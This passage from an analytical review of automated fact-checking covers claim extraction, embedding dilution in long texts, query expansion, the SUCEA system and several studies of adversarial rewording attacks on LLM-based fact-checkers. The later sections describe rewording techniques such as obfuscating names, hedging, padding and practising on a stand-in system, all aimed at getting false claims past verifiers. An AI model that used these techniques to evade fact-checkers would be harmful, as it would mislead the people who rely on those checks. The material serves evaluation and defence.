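The second column of figures matters most for catching hidden falsehoods. Claimify missed about one checkable detail in eight and VeriScore missed nearly half, although almost everything they extracted was faithful to the source. Even the poor Tarnwick extraction would score 100% on entailment. DnD missed the least, but it produced more than twice as many claims as Claimify, and each would need a search.

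Grading by entailment can even penalize the extraction that a fact-checker needs. The heritage expert could be wrong, so her saying that the tower was green doesn't entail that it was. A strict grader would therefore mark down "The tower was green", although that is the claim to check.

Missing context was a problem for all four methods. With Google as the search engine, adding the context changed the verdict for 11.5% to 13% of claims. Claimify did slightly better than the other three.

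GPT-4o both extracted and graded the claims, though Metropolitansky and Larson checked samples by hand and agreed with 97% of its coverage labels. The larger limitation is that the Copilot answers were not written to hide anything. If models tend to miss details in subordinate clauses, a hostile writer could make them miss far more than one in eight.

### Stage-by-stage tests in 2026

A model that gives accurate verdicts may still be bad at extraction. Lin and colleagues ranked 16 models released in 2024 and 2025 on each stage, and Llama 4 Maverick came fifth for verdict accuracy but fifteenth for extraction. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most accurate verdicts but came fifth for extraction, 142 Elo points behind OpenAI's o3. With that gap, the judges, which were also language models, would prefer o3's extraction about 69% of the time. The inputs were single complex claims, so the models had to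 split a claim rather than find one in an article.

Other tests skip the step of finding the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in detail from the evidence store to the verdict, but it starts from ready-made claims. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, concludes that automated systems largely lack a specified operation for constructing the claim.

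*EAVer* (2026) scores the extraction of claims from long answers. It counts an extracted claim as correct if its wording is at least 50% similar to a reference claim, so a version of the Tarnwick claim with the wrong colour would probably be counted as correct.

Errors in extracting a claim are hard to notice later. *CAAFC* (2026), which describes a fact-checker that also corrects false claims, reports that these errors are not self-correcting, cannot be detected automatically and directly affect the verdict. Irrelevant search results are easier to spot because they lead the system to mark the claim as unverifiable.

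### Whether splitting claims helps

Extraction can also introduce errors. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which describes a tool for checking medical answers, found needless splitting in 12 of the 50 sets of extracted claims it inspected. Invented claims were rarer, at 6%, and the tool's verification step flagged them as unsupported. This helps find bad extractions, but a fact-checker that attributes such a claim to the article will raise a false alarm.

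Some researchers doubt that splitting claims is worthwhile. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims into two to four facts each made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while costing two to four times as much. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight drop in performance, which it attributes to a rule that rejected a claim if any part lacked support. However, *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting helped with numerical claims, especially partly correct ones, because it led to better evidence.

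Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation that fits most of these results. They split 399 complex claims from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the evidence for each part. Splitting significantly improved the results only when the model received each part with its own evidence. When the model received all the evidence again after every part, splitting didn't help and often made the results worse. The *MiniCheck* test likewise compared every part with the same document, whereas splitting in *QuanTemp* improved the search for evidence.

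Claims have no natural size, either. ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences in *Factcheck-Bench* (2023). In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), Lu, Ziems and colleagues found that each verifying model worked best with claims of a particular size. They trained a system to choose the size, which raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points.

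That advantage did not hold up in a later comparison. Magomere and colleagues tested several methods on six sets of text, and the ones that split very little or very finely did worst:

| Method | Average number of statements | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' method | 1.66 | 65.9% |
| Magomere and colleagues' method | 8.14 | 71.8% |
| VeriScore | 8.33 | 69.8% |
| FActScore | 22.92 | 65.5% |

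FActScore and VeriScore were much less accurate on long text than on single sentences. On full Copilot answers, FActScore produced about 73 statements per answer and VeriScore 28. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on true and false texts, was 50.2% and 52.2%, and guessing would give 50%. On single sentences from ChatGPT, it was 72.6% and 82.3%. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the sentences came with evidence from Wikipedia and the long answers with results from Google. The model that extracted the statements was also small and old by the standards of December 2026.

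Most of the experiments that provide evidence against splitting began with claims of one or two sentences, which a checker could leave whole. A 500-word article has to be split, so the checker must decide how far to go. Akhter and colleagues' result suggests splitting it only into statements that can each have their own evidence. For example, a checker could search for evidence that "Tarnwick council painted the Tarnwick lighthouse green in 2019", but not that "The paint was green", because the shorter statement doesn't identify the paint.

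## Searching for evidence with a long text

A fact-checker that doesn't first extract individual statements from an article has to search with the whole text, or a large piece of it. The search may then return pages related to other parts of the article but none about the false claim.

Sometimes the search query leaves out the claim. Embedding models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many older models process only the first 512, or about 380 English words. They ignore the rest without warning. In a 500-word article of 25 sentences, roughly the last six would have no effect on the query. The green paint in sentence 14 of the Tarnwick article would be included, but a writer could easily have put it in sentence 22, where the model would ignore it. Newer models accept thousands of tokens, so an article of this length fits.

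Padding affects keyword search differently, by giving other pages more words to match. Suppose "Tarnwick" and "lighthouse" are worth three points each, and "council", "green" and "2019" one point each. If the query is the claim alone, the council notice scores 8 and the tourist guide scores 6. Using the full article as the query adds "harbour", worth two points, and "walk", "view", "opening" and "hours", worth one each. Only the guide contains these words, so it now scores 12 and ranks first, while the notice still scores 8.

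### A toy model of averaging

Embedding search has to compress the whole article into one list of numbers. Many models do this by pooling, which means averaging the lists they compute for the individual tokens.

Give each sentence an arrow of length 1, and let the article's embedding be the average of its sentence arrows. Assume that the evidence points in exactly the same direction as the claim. The article has 20 sentences: the claim and 19 others that are unrelated to it and to each other, so all 20 arrows are at right angles. By Pythagoras, their sum has length √20. The claim contributes 1 to that sum in its own direction, and dividing by 20 to get the average doesn't change the angle. The similarity between the article and the evidence is therefore

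$$\cos(\text{article}, \text{evidence}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.22$$

Now suppose that each of the 19 sentences has a cosine of 0.7 with the claim, and that whatever else they say is unrelated. Each one adds 0.7 in the claim's direction and √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71, in a direction of its own. The total in the claim's direction is 1 + 19 × 0.7 = 14.3. The 19 remainders are at right angles to each other, so together they come to only √(19 × 0.51), or about 3.1. This gives

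$$\cos(\text{article}, \text{evidence}) = \frac{14.3}{\sqrt{14.3^2 + 3.1^2}} \approx 0.98$$

Both articles have 20 sentences, so the difference comes entirely from their subject matter. A text of just five unrelated sentences would reach only 1/√5, or 0.45. In this model, changing the subject dilutes a claim far more than length does.

The second article is a favourable case, though, because every sentence in it is about the claim. The microchip article from Aldahoul and Zaki's experiment was like this, which may help explain why their system still caught 99.3% of the false texts. In the Tarnwick article, the claim is one detail among many about the same place. We can model this with 20 sentences, one of them the claim, where every pair has a cosine of 0.7. A general page about the shared subject then scores 0.99, higher than the matching evidence, which scores 0.85.

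| The 20 sentences | Evidence that matches the claim | Another page, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 0.22 | 0.45 (covers four of the other subjects) |
| Each of the 19 others close to the claim | 0.98 | 0.72 (matches one of the other sentences) |
| All equally close to each other | 0.85 | 0.99 (covers the shared subject in general) |

A search ranks pages against each other, so a page's score relative to other pages matters more than the score itself. In the first and third rows, the wrong page ranks higher. Padding that stays on the subject keeps the query close to pages on the right topic, but the search may still miss the one page that mentions the paint.

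Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a general version of this result. For a text of k sentences, let D be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between pairs of sentences. Then the average cosine between the text and its own sentences is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k} \, D}$$

The average cosine equals the length of the averaged arrow, which shrinks when the sentence arrows point in different directions and partly cancel out. With k = 20 and D = 1, the formula gives 0.22 again. With D = 0.3, it gives 0.92 for two sentences, 0.87 for five and 0.85 for 20, and it never falls below 0.84 however long the text becomes. After the first few sentences, extra length therefore lowers the average cosine very little, as long as the writer stays on the subject.

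### What the toy model leaves out

Gao and colleagues present averaging separate sentence embeddings as an approximation of how real models embed a text. In real models, the numbers for each word depend on the words around it, including those in other sentences. Some models also weight words unequally, or take their embedding from a special token that gathers information from the whole text.

In practice, even unrelated sentences usually have a cosine above zero. Gao and colleagues measured an average cosine between sentences from scientific abstracts of about 0.14 with one embedding model, all-mpnet, and 0.77 with another, e5-large. By their formula, a text of 20 such sentences would have an average cosine with its own sentences of 0.42 with all-mpnet and 0.88 with e5-large. The e5-large figure is higher because that model gives almost any two sentences a high cosine, so it doesn't show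 that the model preserves a claim better. A similarity threshold chosen for one model will give very different results with another.

The toy evidence also matches the claim perfectly, while evidence that refutes a claim usually differs from it in some detail. In the earlier example, the council notice scored only 0.8 against the bare claim, so it started with a smaller lead than the toy evidence.

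### How real embedding models behave

Gao and colleagues tested whether their formula's main prediction holds for real models. They took ten sentences from consecutive lines, from scattered places in one document, or at random from a collection, and joined them into one text. They compared the text's embedding with those of its sentences. The more varied the sentences were, the further the text's embedding was from them. The rank correlation between variety and distance, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was between 0.82 and 0.99 in all 25 combinations of five models and five collections. The test involved no search, so it applies equally to a long query and a long stored page.

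The harm done by length alone is less clear. Embeddings of long texts tend to be close together, which researchers call length-induced embedding collapse. One explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a model updates each word's numbers using those of other words, smooths out differences between words. This effect is stronger in longer texts, so their embeddings end up more alike.

Gao and colleagues argue that the real causes are pooling and what they call semantic shift, meaning how much a text's subject changes along the way. To separate this from length, they lengthened every sentence in a collection in three ways: by repeating it, by adding the sentences that followed it, or by adding random sentences. They then searched with 1,000 of the original sentences and checked whether the top result was still the entry built from the same sentence. For the embedding model bge-large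 and the scientific abstracts, the results were roughly as follows:

| How the stored sentences were lengthened | Same top result, 2 sentences | Same top result, 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sentence | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Adding the sentences that followed | 72% | 42% |
| Adding random sentences | 72% | 57% |

Repetition did almost no harm, which supports the view that length alone is not the main problem. The other two rows fit the theory less well. Random sentences change the subject more, so they should have done more damage. Gao and colleagues state that they did, but at ten sentences the figures for the top result show the opposite.

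The scoring method may be part of the reason. When each entry contains a sentence and the nine after it, neighbouring entries share nine of their ten sentences, but the score counts only the entry that begins with the query sentence. A search that returned the entry starting one sentence earlier would count as a failure, although a fact-checker could use that entry just as well, so the 42% probably overstates the damage.

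These searches used short queries on long stored texts, the reverse of searching with an expanded article. Cosine similarity does not depend on which text is the query, so a long query should cause the same dilution. The effect on rankings may differ, because lengthening the stored texts changes every candidate, while lengthening the query changes only the text they are compared with.

*Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that lengthening a text shifts its embedding even when the meaning should stay the same. The shift was severe in models after contrastive training, which teaches a model to place similar texts close together and different ones far apart. It was much weaker in the same models before that training. Embedding models for search commonly go through contrastive training.

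*ALEE* (2026) comes closer to a fact-checker's problem by testing whether embedding models detect a change in a single sentence. On one set of texts, average scores were 9.4% lower for texts of several sentences than for single sentences, and 15.4% lower for paragraphs. On another set, the drop from sentences to paragraphs was 16.0%.

The toy model gives a reason to expect this. Suppose changing "green" to "red" produces a sentence with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original. If that sentence is one of 20 on the same subject, the two versions of the article have a cosine similarity above 0.999. A search with either version could easily find pages about the lighthouse, but it would have almost no information about which colour to look for.

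### Short pages, early mentions and exact words

The stored pages can cause search errors even when the query is short. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested embedding-based search models with questions about single facts, such as where a person was born. For each test, they wrote 250 pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared the scores the models gave the two documents in each pair.

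The models scored a sentence containing the answer higher on its own than when more text followed it. They also scored documents higher when the answer came at the start, when the document repeated the name in the question, and when it spelled the name exactly as the question did. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that unrelated text "pollutes" a document's embedding, which is the same effect as dilution.

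They then combined several of these preferences in one test. One document contained the answer, but with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. The other repeated the name from the question and added a sentence that mentioned the name but not the answer. A model succeeded if it gave the first document the higher score.

| Model | Preferred the document with the answer |
|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% |
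| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| ColBERT v2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

In the toy model, one sentence among eight unrelated ones has a cosine of at most 1/√9, or 0.33, with its own document, so averaging could explain part of the poor result. It can't explain all of it, because ColBERT keeps a separate embedding for every token instead of one for the whole document, and it still failed more than nine times in ten. Fayyaz and colleagues designed the pairs to be as hard as possible, so the percentages don't measure how often a search fails on ordinary pages.

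This experiment, too, tested long documents rather than long queries. A model that uses the same encoder for both may well give less weight to a claim near the end of a long query, but Fayyaz and colleagues did not test that. A designer therefore has reason to split up the stored pages as well as the incoming text. Otherwise a correction in the ninth paragraph of a council report may rank below a short page that just repeats "Tarnwick lighthouse".

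### When the checker expands the claim itself

Some checkers make their queries longer on purpose. In HyDE, a language model writes a hypothetical document, a short passage of the kind that might confirm or refute the claim. The system then searches with the average of the passage's and the claim's embeddings. Query2doc adds a generated passage to the claim for keyword search. The passage may contain errors, but the checker uses it only for searching and never as evidence.

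A generated passage about the repainting of a lighthouse should share more words and meaning with a council notice than the bare claim does. The same process produces an expanded text, but here the checker decides what to add and can preserve the claim's weight. In HyDE with one generated passage, the claim makes up half of the average. Even if the passage were unrelated, the toy model would give the query a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71, with the matching evidence, compared with 0.22 for the article of unrelated sentences.

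In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) repeated the claim five times before adding the Query2doc passage. In the keyword example above, five copies of the claim plus the padding words would give the council notice 40 points and the tourist guide 36, so the notice would rank first again. Neither method helps with a long article unless the checker has already found the claim.

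Yoon and colleagues tested both methods on three sets of short claims, using seven language models from 2024 or earlier. Expansion improved the search on average in all three sets. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on FEVER, with recall counted over the top five search results.

| Search method | Recall, claim alone | Recall, with expansion | Macro-F1 of verdicts, claim alone | Macro-F1 of verdicts, with expansion |
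|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (Query2doc) | 31.0% | 36.4% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Embeddings (HyDE) | 26.8% | 37.3% | 53.1% | 55.6% |

HyDE raised recall by more than ten points but the verdict score by only 2.5 points.

Researchers disagree about why expansion works. FEVER draws its evidence from Wikipedia, which language models have almost certainly seen in training. A model that remembers the relevant article can write down the answer, and the search then only has to find text that resembles it. Yoon and colleagues call this knowledge leakage. To look for it, they checked whether each generated passage contained a sentence that the correct evidence entailed. Between 27.6% and 83.5% of passages did, depending on the model, method and dataset.

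Expansion seemed to help only in those cases. With HyDE on FEVER, recall was 40.0% for claims whose passages contained such a sentence and 23.4% for the rest. Recall without expansion was 26.8%, which suggests that a passage written without the relevant knowledge makes the search worse.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because the 26.8% is an average over all the claims. Claims about obscure subjects are probably harder for any search, and a model is also least likely to know about them. A fair test would compare searches with and without expansion on the same obscure claims. The check for leaked knowledge is also quite loose. For example, evidence that the council repainted the Tarnwick lighthouse red and white entails "Tarnwick has a lighthouse", which a model could guess from the claim alone. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that training data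 caused the improvement.

If a model remembers a fact that leads to good evidence, the fact-checker should use it. But benchmark results may not carry over to new or local claims, which are often the ones that most need checking. A model is unlikely to remember, for example, what a small town's council did to its lighthouse. If the false claim is that the council painted it green, a made-up passage could describe the green paint in detail and pull the search towards pages that repeat the claim.

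### Searching piece by piece

The most direct way to reduce dilution is to search with smaller pieces of the text. The toy model shows the trade-off for a 20-sentence article. The last column gives the claim's similarity to its evidence in the worst case, when all the sentences are unrelated.

| Sentences per search | Searches | Worst-case similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.32 |
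| 5 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 |

Searching sentence by sentence gives the best similarity but requires 20 times as many searches, and a model must read the pages each search returns. Single sentences also lose their context, such as what "this shade of green" refers to. Overlapping pieces of two or three sentences reduce this problem, but they mean more searches or more dilution.

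Even a single sentence can contain details unrelated to the claim being checked, such as the aside about green paint in a sentence about the view. A standalone statement of the claim, extracted from the sentence, makes a better search query.

A checker that searches for evidence should keep the best matches for each piece of an article. A system that looks for known falsehoods can compare every piece with its store and keep only the single best match, because one match is enough for a warning. The same rule fails when the checker searches for evidence. An accurate sentence about opening hours will match a tourist guide almost perfectly, while the false claim matches the notice that refutes it less closely. If the checker keeps only the best match for the whole article, it will keep the guide and discard the notice.

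Dividing a text into fixed lengths is crude, since drift in subject causes most of the harm to the search. Gao and colleagues built a splitter that starts a new piece when the next sentence would push the drift above a threshold. It measures drift by adding up the distances between neighbouring sentences and multiplying the total by the average distance between all pairs in the piece. They compared the pieces with paragraph breaks chosen by human writers. With pieces of about three sentences, their splitter's F1 score on scientific abstracts was 0.47, compared with 0.25 for fixed lengths and 0.21 for a common method that compares only neighbouring sentences. The advantage shrank with longer pieces.

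The splitter has to embed every sentence before the search begins, which takes little compute compared with calling a large language model. But its agreement with paragraph breaks doesn't show that it helps a search find better evidence. It also can't separate an aside from the rest of a sentence, because it only splits text between sentences.

### Reranking the results

Another defence, called reranking, is to retrieve more pages than the checker needs and reorder them with a stronger model. The model processes the claim and each page together, so it can detect that the council notice mentions paint and the tourist guide doesn't. Reranking can't recover a page that the first search missed.

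Reranking also takes a lot of computation when the text is long. If an article yields 12 statements and each search returns ten passages of 100 words, the model has to read 12,000 words. The checker should rank the passages separately for each statement. If it picks the ten most relevant to the whole article, passages about the harbour walk may again displace those about the paint claim.

### SUCEA: splitting and editing the claim

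*SUCEA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines splitting and reranking with query rewriting. A language model splits a claim into parts that each make sense alone. The system searches for evidence on each part, and the model edits the part using the results. After a second search with the edited parts, the model reranks all the evidence, keeps the best passages and gives a verdict on the original claim.

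One example is a claim about the reception of *Sons and Lovers* that describes the book as its author's third novel without naming the author. The first search misses the right passage but returns one that mentions D. H. Lawrence. The model adds his name to the query, and the second search finds a passage that describes the book as his third published novel.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested SUCEA on 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a game in which players write claims to deceive each other, and on 358 more complex claims from a dataset called WiCE. The system searched 21 million passages from Wikipedia. These are the accuracy figures with GPT-4o-mini as the language model:

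| Claims | Search method | Plain search and verdict | SUCEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolMeTwice | Embeddings | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| FoolMeTwice | Keywords | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| WiCE | Embeddings | 33.7% | 39.0% |
| WiCE | Keywords | 27.3% | 33.2% |

The improvement was consistent and was similar with Llama 3.1 70B. It was modest in absolute terms, because 7.5 points on FoolMeTwice is 15 claims. The best of the competing methods, which split claims but didn't edit them, reached 70.0% with embeddings on the same set.

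Better evidence can't explain all of SUCEA's accuracy. With embeddings and GPT-4o-mini, its top ten results included at least one relevant passage for only 54% of the FoolMeTwice claims, yet it judged 75% of all the claims correctly. Guessing would get about half of them right, and the model may have learned some of the facts from Wikipedia during training. As with HyDE, accuracy could be lower on recent local claims.

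Removing one step at a time showed which steps helped the search. The figures are the share of FoolMeTwice claims for which the search returned a relevant passage in its top ten results, again with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | Keywords | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33.5% | 54.0% |
| No splitting | 32.5% | 52.5% |
| No editing | 26.0% | 53.0% |
| Editing without looking at the evidence | 25.0% | 51.5% |

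Editing mattered much more for keyword search, which depends on exact words. It helped only when the model was given the results of the first search, and rewriting the claim without them was slightly worse than leaving it unchanged. Splitting made little difference here, although removing it lowered the score by seven points with Llama and keyword search. The researchers did not test the system without reranking, so we don't know how much reranking contributed.

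Editing can distort the claim, because the instructions also tell the model to correct factual errors. If the first search finds the council notice, the model may change "painted its lighthouse green" to "painted its lighthouse red and white". The new wording is an excellent query, but it no longer states the original claim. A checker that judged the new wording could confirm its own correction and label the falsehood true. SUCEA avoids this by comparing the evidence with the original claim at the end, and any checker that edits its queries needs to do the same.

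The model can also introduce errors. In a sample of 50 edits, 6% contained invented information. The failures the researchers examined included parts that were too small to search for, edits that misdirected the search by drawing on the model's own memory, and edits that copied in everything the first search had found. Copying everything recreates the padded query that splitting was meant to prevent.

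SUCEA has not been tested on articles. Its test claims were short, averaging 14 tokens in FoolMeTwice and 24 in WiCE, and the FoolMeTwice claims were hard because of their wording, not because of the text around them. Longer text would need many more searches and model calls. Each part of a claim needs up to two searches and two model calls, one to make the part understandable on its own and one to edit it. Splitting, reranking and the verdict add three more calls. A claim with three parts therefore needs up to six searches and nine calls, and an article with 12 statements would need up to 24 searches and 27 calls. Further rounds of searching and editing improved the results, but most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

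## Claims reworded to mislead checkers that search the web

A writer can also mislead a search by rewording the claim itself, which adds very little text. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used language models to reword short claims and tried to preserve their meaning. The results were lightly edited claims, usually one sentence long. They are still relevant to expanded texts, because a model that writes an article around a claim also has to reword the claim to fit it in.

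### Ten tries against four systems

Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) attacked four fact-checkers in *CAMOUFLAGE*, using 500 political claims that PolitiFact had judged. Two of the fact-checkers, Verifact and ICL, are research systems that combine Google search with a language model. The others are ClaimBuster, one of the oldest automated fact-checkers, and Perplexity, a commercial search service built on language models. All four ran on models from 2025 or earlier.

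GPT-4o reworded each claim, and the attacker received only the checker's verdict of true or false on the new version. If the verdict stayed correct, or the rewrite failed automatic tests of meaning and readability, GPT-4o tried again, up to ten times. The attack success rate is the share of claims that a checker judged correctly at first and got wrong after rewording.

| System | Accuracy on original claims | Success, same instructions every time | Success, instructions revised after each failure |
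|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 71.2% | 20.11% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 35.92% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 95.02% | 97.02% |
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 14.55% | 19.95% |

Revising the instructions helped, but trying again with the same ones achieved most of the success.

The ClaimBuster figure needs some discounting because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer, and ClaimBuster often gave that answer to reworded claims. A checker that gives this answer fails to catch a false claim but doesn't call the claim true. The average success rate is 46.92% across all four systems and about 30% without ClaimBuster.

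The rates also mix two kinds of failure. About 15% of the claims in the full dataset were true, and rewording one of those counted as a success if the checker rejected it. Bethany and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately.

### Longer, vaguer and harder to read

The original claims averaged 103 characters, and the successful rewrites averaged between 132 and 159, depending on the system, which is 28% to 54% longer. The rewrites also used more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". The average reading-ease score fell from 64 for the originals, roughly the level of an American eighth-grader, to about 40 for the rewrites, which is college level.

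The comparison can't show whether length misled the checkers, because Bethany and colleagues compared successful rewrites with the originals and not with the rewrites that failed. GPT-4o may lengthen and hedge nearly every claim it rewords, including the ones that mislead no checker. The changes in hedging, length and reading ease are also linked. Hedging adds words, and the reading-ease formula rates longer sentences as harder to read even if their vocabulary stays the same.

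To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would need some rewrites that add words without hedging and others that hedge without changing the length. The rewrites here also add only five to ten words, which is poor evidence about the effect of adding several hundred.

### Attacks prepared on a different system

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacked three fact-checkers that search the open web. HiSS splits a claim into parts and answers questions about each, LEMMA writes several search queries, and DEFAME selects which search tools to use and how far to search. The attacker practised rewording claims on a stand-in, a version of GPT-4o with web search, and then used the finished versions on the real targets. Limiting how many times a user can submit a text would therefore not stop this kind of attack.

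The rewrites used three kinds of changes. The first disrupts the search by using rare synonyms, describing people or places instead of naming them, adding irrelevant background, and scattering the keywords across the sentence. The second makes the reasoning harder, for example with nested clauses, double negatives, or true but irrelevant statements. The third turns a direct statement into a puzzle with several steps, so the checker must first work out, for instance, that "the tower at the end of the harbour walk" is the Tarnwick lighthouse.

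Irrelevant background and scattered keywords are padding and dilution on a very small scale. Ou and colleagues don't report the length of the rewrites or separate results for each family, so readers can't tell how much of the damage came from added text.

| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% |
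| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% |

The test set had 1,642 claims, about half of them true, so guessing would score about 50%. After the attack, LEMMA and DEFAME scored barely above that. LEMMA's precision and recall imply that it gave the same verdict to nearly four claims in five. Simpler attacks that misspelled words or swapped in lookalike characters succeeded only 4% to 12% of the time.

Part of the drop may occur because rewording a claim makes published fact-checks of it harder to find. The stand-in scored 90.5% on the original claims, and Ou and colleagues explain that it often found fact-checks containing the exact claim and its verdict. Nobody has yet published a fact-check of a new falsehood, so the checker would start from a lower score and rewording might reduce it by less.

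### When less text does more harm

The best evidence against length as the main cause comes from *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* by Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026). They had a small model rewrite claims using persuasion techniques common in disinformation, such as slogans and appeals to patriotism. The rewrites were on average only 1.44 tokens longer than the originals. The fact-checking systems used evidence from Wikipedia, not the open web.

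They tested the search and the verdict separately. For the search, they measured recall over the top five results. For the verdict, they gave RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, the correct evidence and counted how often it accepted a reworded false claim after rejecting the original. Both drops in recall below are averages over two sets of claims, FEVER and FEVEROUS, which has longer claims.

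| Technique | Change in tokens | Fall in recall, keywords (points) | Fall in recall, embeddings (points) | False claims accepted, FEVER | False claims accepted, FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | −0.4 | 54 | 44 | 38% | 15% |
| Slogan | −9.0 | 29 | 27 | 7% | 18% |
| Appeal to values | +1.0 | 29 | 17 | 11% | 4% |
| Guilt by association | +4.2 | 16 | 8 | 4% | 2% |
| Whataboutism | +3.7 | 15 | 8 | 2% | 2% |
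| Flag waving | +2.3 | 14 | 7 | 10% | 6% |
| Conversation killer | −4.0 | 14 | 9 | 1% | 1% |
| Appeal to hypocrisy | +5.5 | 12 | 4 | 2% | 1% |
| Red herring | +10.4 | 11 | 3 | 1% | 1% |
| Casting doubt | +2.7 | 11 | 4 | 1% | 3% |
| Appeal to popularity | +0.8 | 11 | 5 | 5% | 6% |
| Loaded language | +1.7 | 9 | 2 | 4% | 3% |
| Name calling | −3.1 | 9 | 8 | 2% | 3% |
| Appeal to authority | +1.3 | 7 | 2 | 7% | 4% |
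| Repetition | +4.6 | 6 | 2 | 25% | 10% |

Obfuscation, which replaces specific details with vague ones, did the most damage to both the search and the verdict, and made claims slightly shorter. Red herrings, which bring in an unrelated topic, added the most text and almost never got a false claim accepted. Repetition hardly affected the search, because it mostly reuses words already in the query, but it drew RoBERTa's attention away from the false part of the claim.

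Obfuscation works so well because it can remove the name a search needs. For example, one claim said that the Malaysian plover's eggs take 50 days to incubate. The rewrite refers only to "the species" and gives the time as "approximately one and a half months". Neither a search nor a human reader could identify the bird from that sentence. In an article, an earlier paragraph might well name the bird, so a checker that identifies what each sentence refers to before searching could avoid much of this problem.

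Even with the right evidence, rewording made RoBERTa reject true claims far more often than accept false ones. When the rewording technique was chosen at random, RoBERTa accepted 7% of the false FEVER claims it had rejected before rewording, but rejected 39% of the true ones it had accepted. A checker with this weakness would raise many false alarms about accurate but opinionated writing.

### Whether a reworded claim is still the same claim

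A rewrite can turn a false claim into a true one. A checker that then answers "true" is right, but an experiment that doesn't check for this change will record a successful attack. Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, measured how often this happens. They had two models rewrite 400 false claims in five ways, and gave the verdict step the same evidence each time instead of searching for it. They counted an attack as successful only if the original false claim could still be recovered from the rewrite.

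Their test breaks the original claim into its subject, relation, object and any details that affect whether it is true, such as dates, quantities and negations. The rewrite must entail all of these but may add other material, so "Visitors love the lighthouse, which Tarnwick council painted green in 2019" passes. "Tarnwick council repainted its lighthouse in 2019" fails because it omits the colour.

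These are some of the results against a verifier based on Gemma-7B, a small Google model, which had judged 375 of the original claims correctly:

| Kind of rewrite | Model that wrote it | Changed the verdict | Changed the verdict and kept the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or weakening details | Mistral-7B | 78.40% | 0.27% |
| Removing or weakening details | GPT-4.1 | 41.07% | 2.13% |
| Making the claim more complex | Mistral-7B | 68.27% | 8.80% |
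| Making the claim more complex | GPT-4.1 | 8.00% | 7.47% |
| Adding unsupported details | GPT-4.1 | 2.93% | 2.93% |

The top row means that 294 rewrites changed the verdict, but only one of them still made the original claim. The gap was smaller against an older verifier based on BERT, where 57.10% of GPT-4.1's more complex rewrites succeeded and 51.66% succeeded with the claim intact. Adding unsupported details is the closest of these methods to padding. When GPT-4.1 did it, every success kept the claim, but there were only 11 successes against Gemma-7B.

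Filtering out rewrites with low embedding similarity to the original claim barely helped. GPT-4.1 changed 154 verdicts by removing or weakening details. Of those rewrites, 151 passed a similarity filter, but only eight kept the original claim. Similarity would be an even worse test for expanded texts, because the added text would dilute the claim.

The entailment test is a much better guide than similarity alone, but it still makes errors. When people checked 400 rewrites, they rejected about 19% of those the test had accepted.

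Cen and colleagues didn't run their test on the other three studies, each of which had its own standard. Bethany and colleagues required each rewrite to score above fixed thresholds on two similarity measures and to pass a check of meaning by GPT-4o. On 200 pairs of claims, these checks accepted nothing that human annotators would have rejected. However, the thresholds had been chosen using the same 200 pairs, so the result is weak evidence of how the checks would perform on new pairs. The annotators also found meaning hard to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, they scored 1.0 for whether a rewrite was coherent and 0.61 for whether it meant the same thing as the original.

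Some of the published successful rewrites do look like different claims from the originals. One original claim was that a law backed by Virginia Democrats barred sheriffs from having military equipment. The rewrite turns the law into a proposal that "suggested with some debate" that sheriffs should face restrictions. Another original claim was that unnamed people passed the flu off as COVID-19. Its rewrite begins "There is a narrative suggesting that", and such a narrative does exist, so "true" is a defensible verdict on the rewrite.

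While refining their rewrites, Ou and colleagues required the two versions of a claim to have a similarity of at least 0.85 and to entail each other. For the final count, they lowered the minimum similarity to 0.7 and required only that the versions not contradict each other. They reasoned that misleading a checker often takes a subtle shift in wording, which can lower these scores even if the factual intent survives.

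But "the council repainted its lighthouse in 2019" would also pass the looser test, because it doesn't contradict the claim about green paint, even though it is true. People must therefore catch such cases. Ou and colleagues had people review every rewrite that met only the looser standard, but they don't report how many there were or how often the reviewers agreed.

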